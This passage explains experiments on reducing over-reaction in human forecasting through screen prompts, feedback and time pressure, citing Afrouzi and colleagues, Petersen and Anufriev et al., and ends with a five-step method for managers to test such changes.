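A prompt can supply a similar starting point without teaching. In March 2021, Afrouzi and colleagues tested two prompts in their forecasting experiment. They randomly assigned about 550 people to the usual screen or to one of two altered versions. One version had a red line at zero, the long-run average. The other made people click on the value from ten rounds earlier before entering a forecast.

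The table shows how far forecasts exceeded the rational forecast per point that the latest value was above the average.

| Screen | One period ahead | Two periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Red line at the average | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Click on an older value | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Both prompts removed most of the over-reaction one period ahead. The line prompt also removed it two periods ahead, but the evidence that the click prompt did so is weak. The estimates are imprecise. The line prompt reduced over-reaction one period ahead by 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.21.

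These averages also include people who saw a series with a persistence of one, for whom a line at zero is misleading. Such a series can wander far from zero, so it counts heavily when the results are pooled. Part of the apparent correction may therefore come from people who had little over-reaction to correct and now reacted too little.

In a later experiment, which Afrouzi and colleagues describe in their appendix, researchers told people that the long-run average was zero. Excluding the series with a persistence of one, over-reaction fell from 0.33 to 0.26 points, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for each person's general optimism. The reductions of 0.12 points with the line and 0.07 with the statement are too imprecise to show that one prompt works better than the other.

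Several other changes made little difference, including the higher pay and the description of the process discussed earlier. Reminding people of their earlier forecasts also helped little. The usual screen marked the forecast a person had made for the same period one round before. When Afrouzi and colleagues removed this mark, the persistence implied by people's forecasts rose only from 0.77 to 0.80 when the true persistence was 0.4, and from 0.62 to 0.63 when it was 0.2.

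A long history on the screen was not enough by itself either. The click may have worked because it made people look at an older value.

Even a complete correction would have improved accuracy only moderately in this task. When draws were independent, outcomes had a standard deviation of 20, and people acted as if 0.45 of the latest deviation would persist. That bias alone raises the typical error from 20 to about 21.9, so removing it would cut the typical error by 9% and leave only unpredictable noise.

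### Feedback and time pressure

Petersen (2014) ran an experiment in which people forecast inflation and the output gap (the difference between what an economy produces and what it could normally produce). Prominently showing people their past forecast errors made them over-react less to those errors and forecast more accurately. The simulated economy also became more stable, which may have made the outcomes easier to predict, so the gain in accuracy may not have come entirely from better judgment.

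Feedback does not always have this effect. In the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, people still over-reacted even though the screen showed them the score for each past forecast. The two tasks differ in too many ways to tell whether the prominence of the feedback explains the different results.

More time to think may not help either. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, studied laboratory markets in which people forecast prices. People under low time pressure extrapolated trends in a self-reinforcing way. Those under high time pressure used simpler adaptive rules, and prices in their markets were less volatile and stayed closer to the asset's fundamental value. But when the markets ran for much longer, prices eventually tended towards that value even without time pressure. A deadline might therefore reduce trend-chasing in a market,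 but this is not evidence that it would improve a buyer's judgment of a single supplier.

### How to try such a measure

A manager who wants forecasters to react less can test the idea in five steps:

1. Check past forecasts for over-reaction. Take each person's first and last forecasts on questions that have closed, recalculate the last forecast with k at 0.7, 1 and 1.3, and compare the scores. If 0.7 does not score best, a general discount is probably the wrong remedy. Also compare the first forecasts with base rates, because a poor start calls for a different correction.
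2. Choose one change that addresses the fault. For example, a purchasing department could print the average punctuality of past new suppliers beside each new supplier's record. Changing the display, the training and the pay together would make it impossible to tell which one worked.
3. Assign the change at random and leave a comparison group untreated. Decide in advance which forecasts to score and when to stop.
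4. Score later forecasts from both groups on the same questions. Include people who skipped the training or ignored the prompt, because dropping them could leave only the keenest people in the treated group.
5. Keep the change only if the treated group's scores improve. Smaller revisions alone are not a success.

A small team may struggle to detect a real improvement. In the tournament study, training improved scores by about 0.1 standard deviations. Judging by the precision of that estimate, a test would need roughly 100 forecasters in each group to detect such an effect 80% of the time, even if each answered as many questions as the tournament forecasters did.

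A smaller team can test a prompt by randomising questions instead of people, showing each forecaster the prompt on half of the questions and comparing their answers with and without it. This does not work for training, because people cannot set aside what they have learned when they answer the other half. A prompt can also carry over if people remember the base rate from one question when they answer the next, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.
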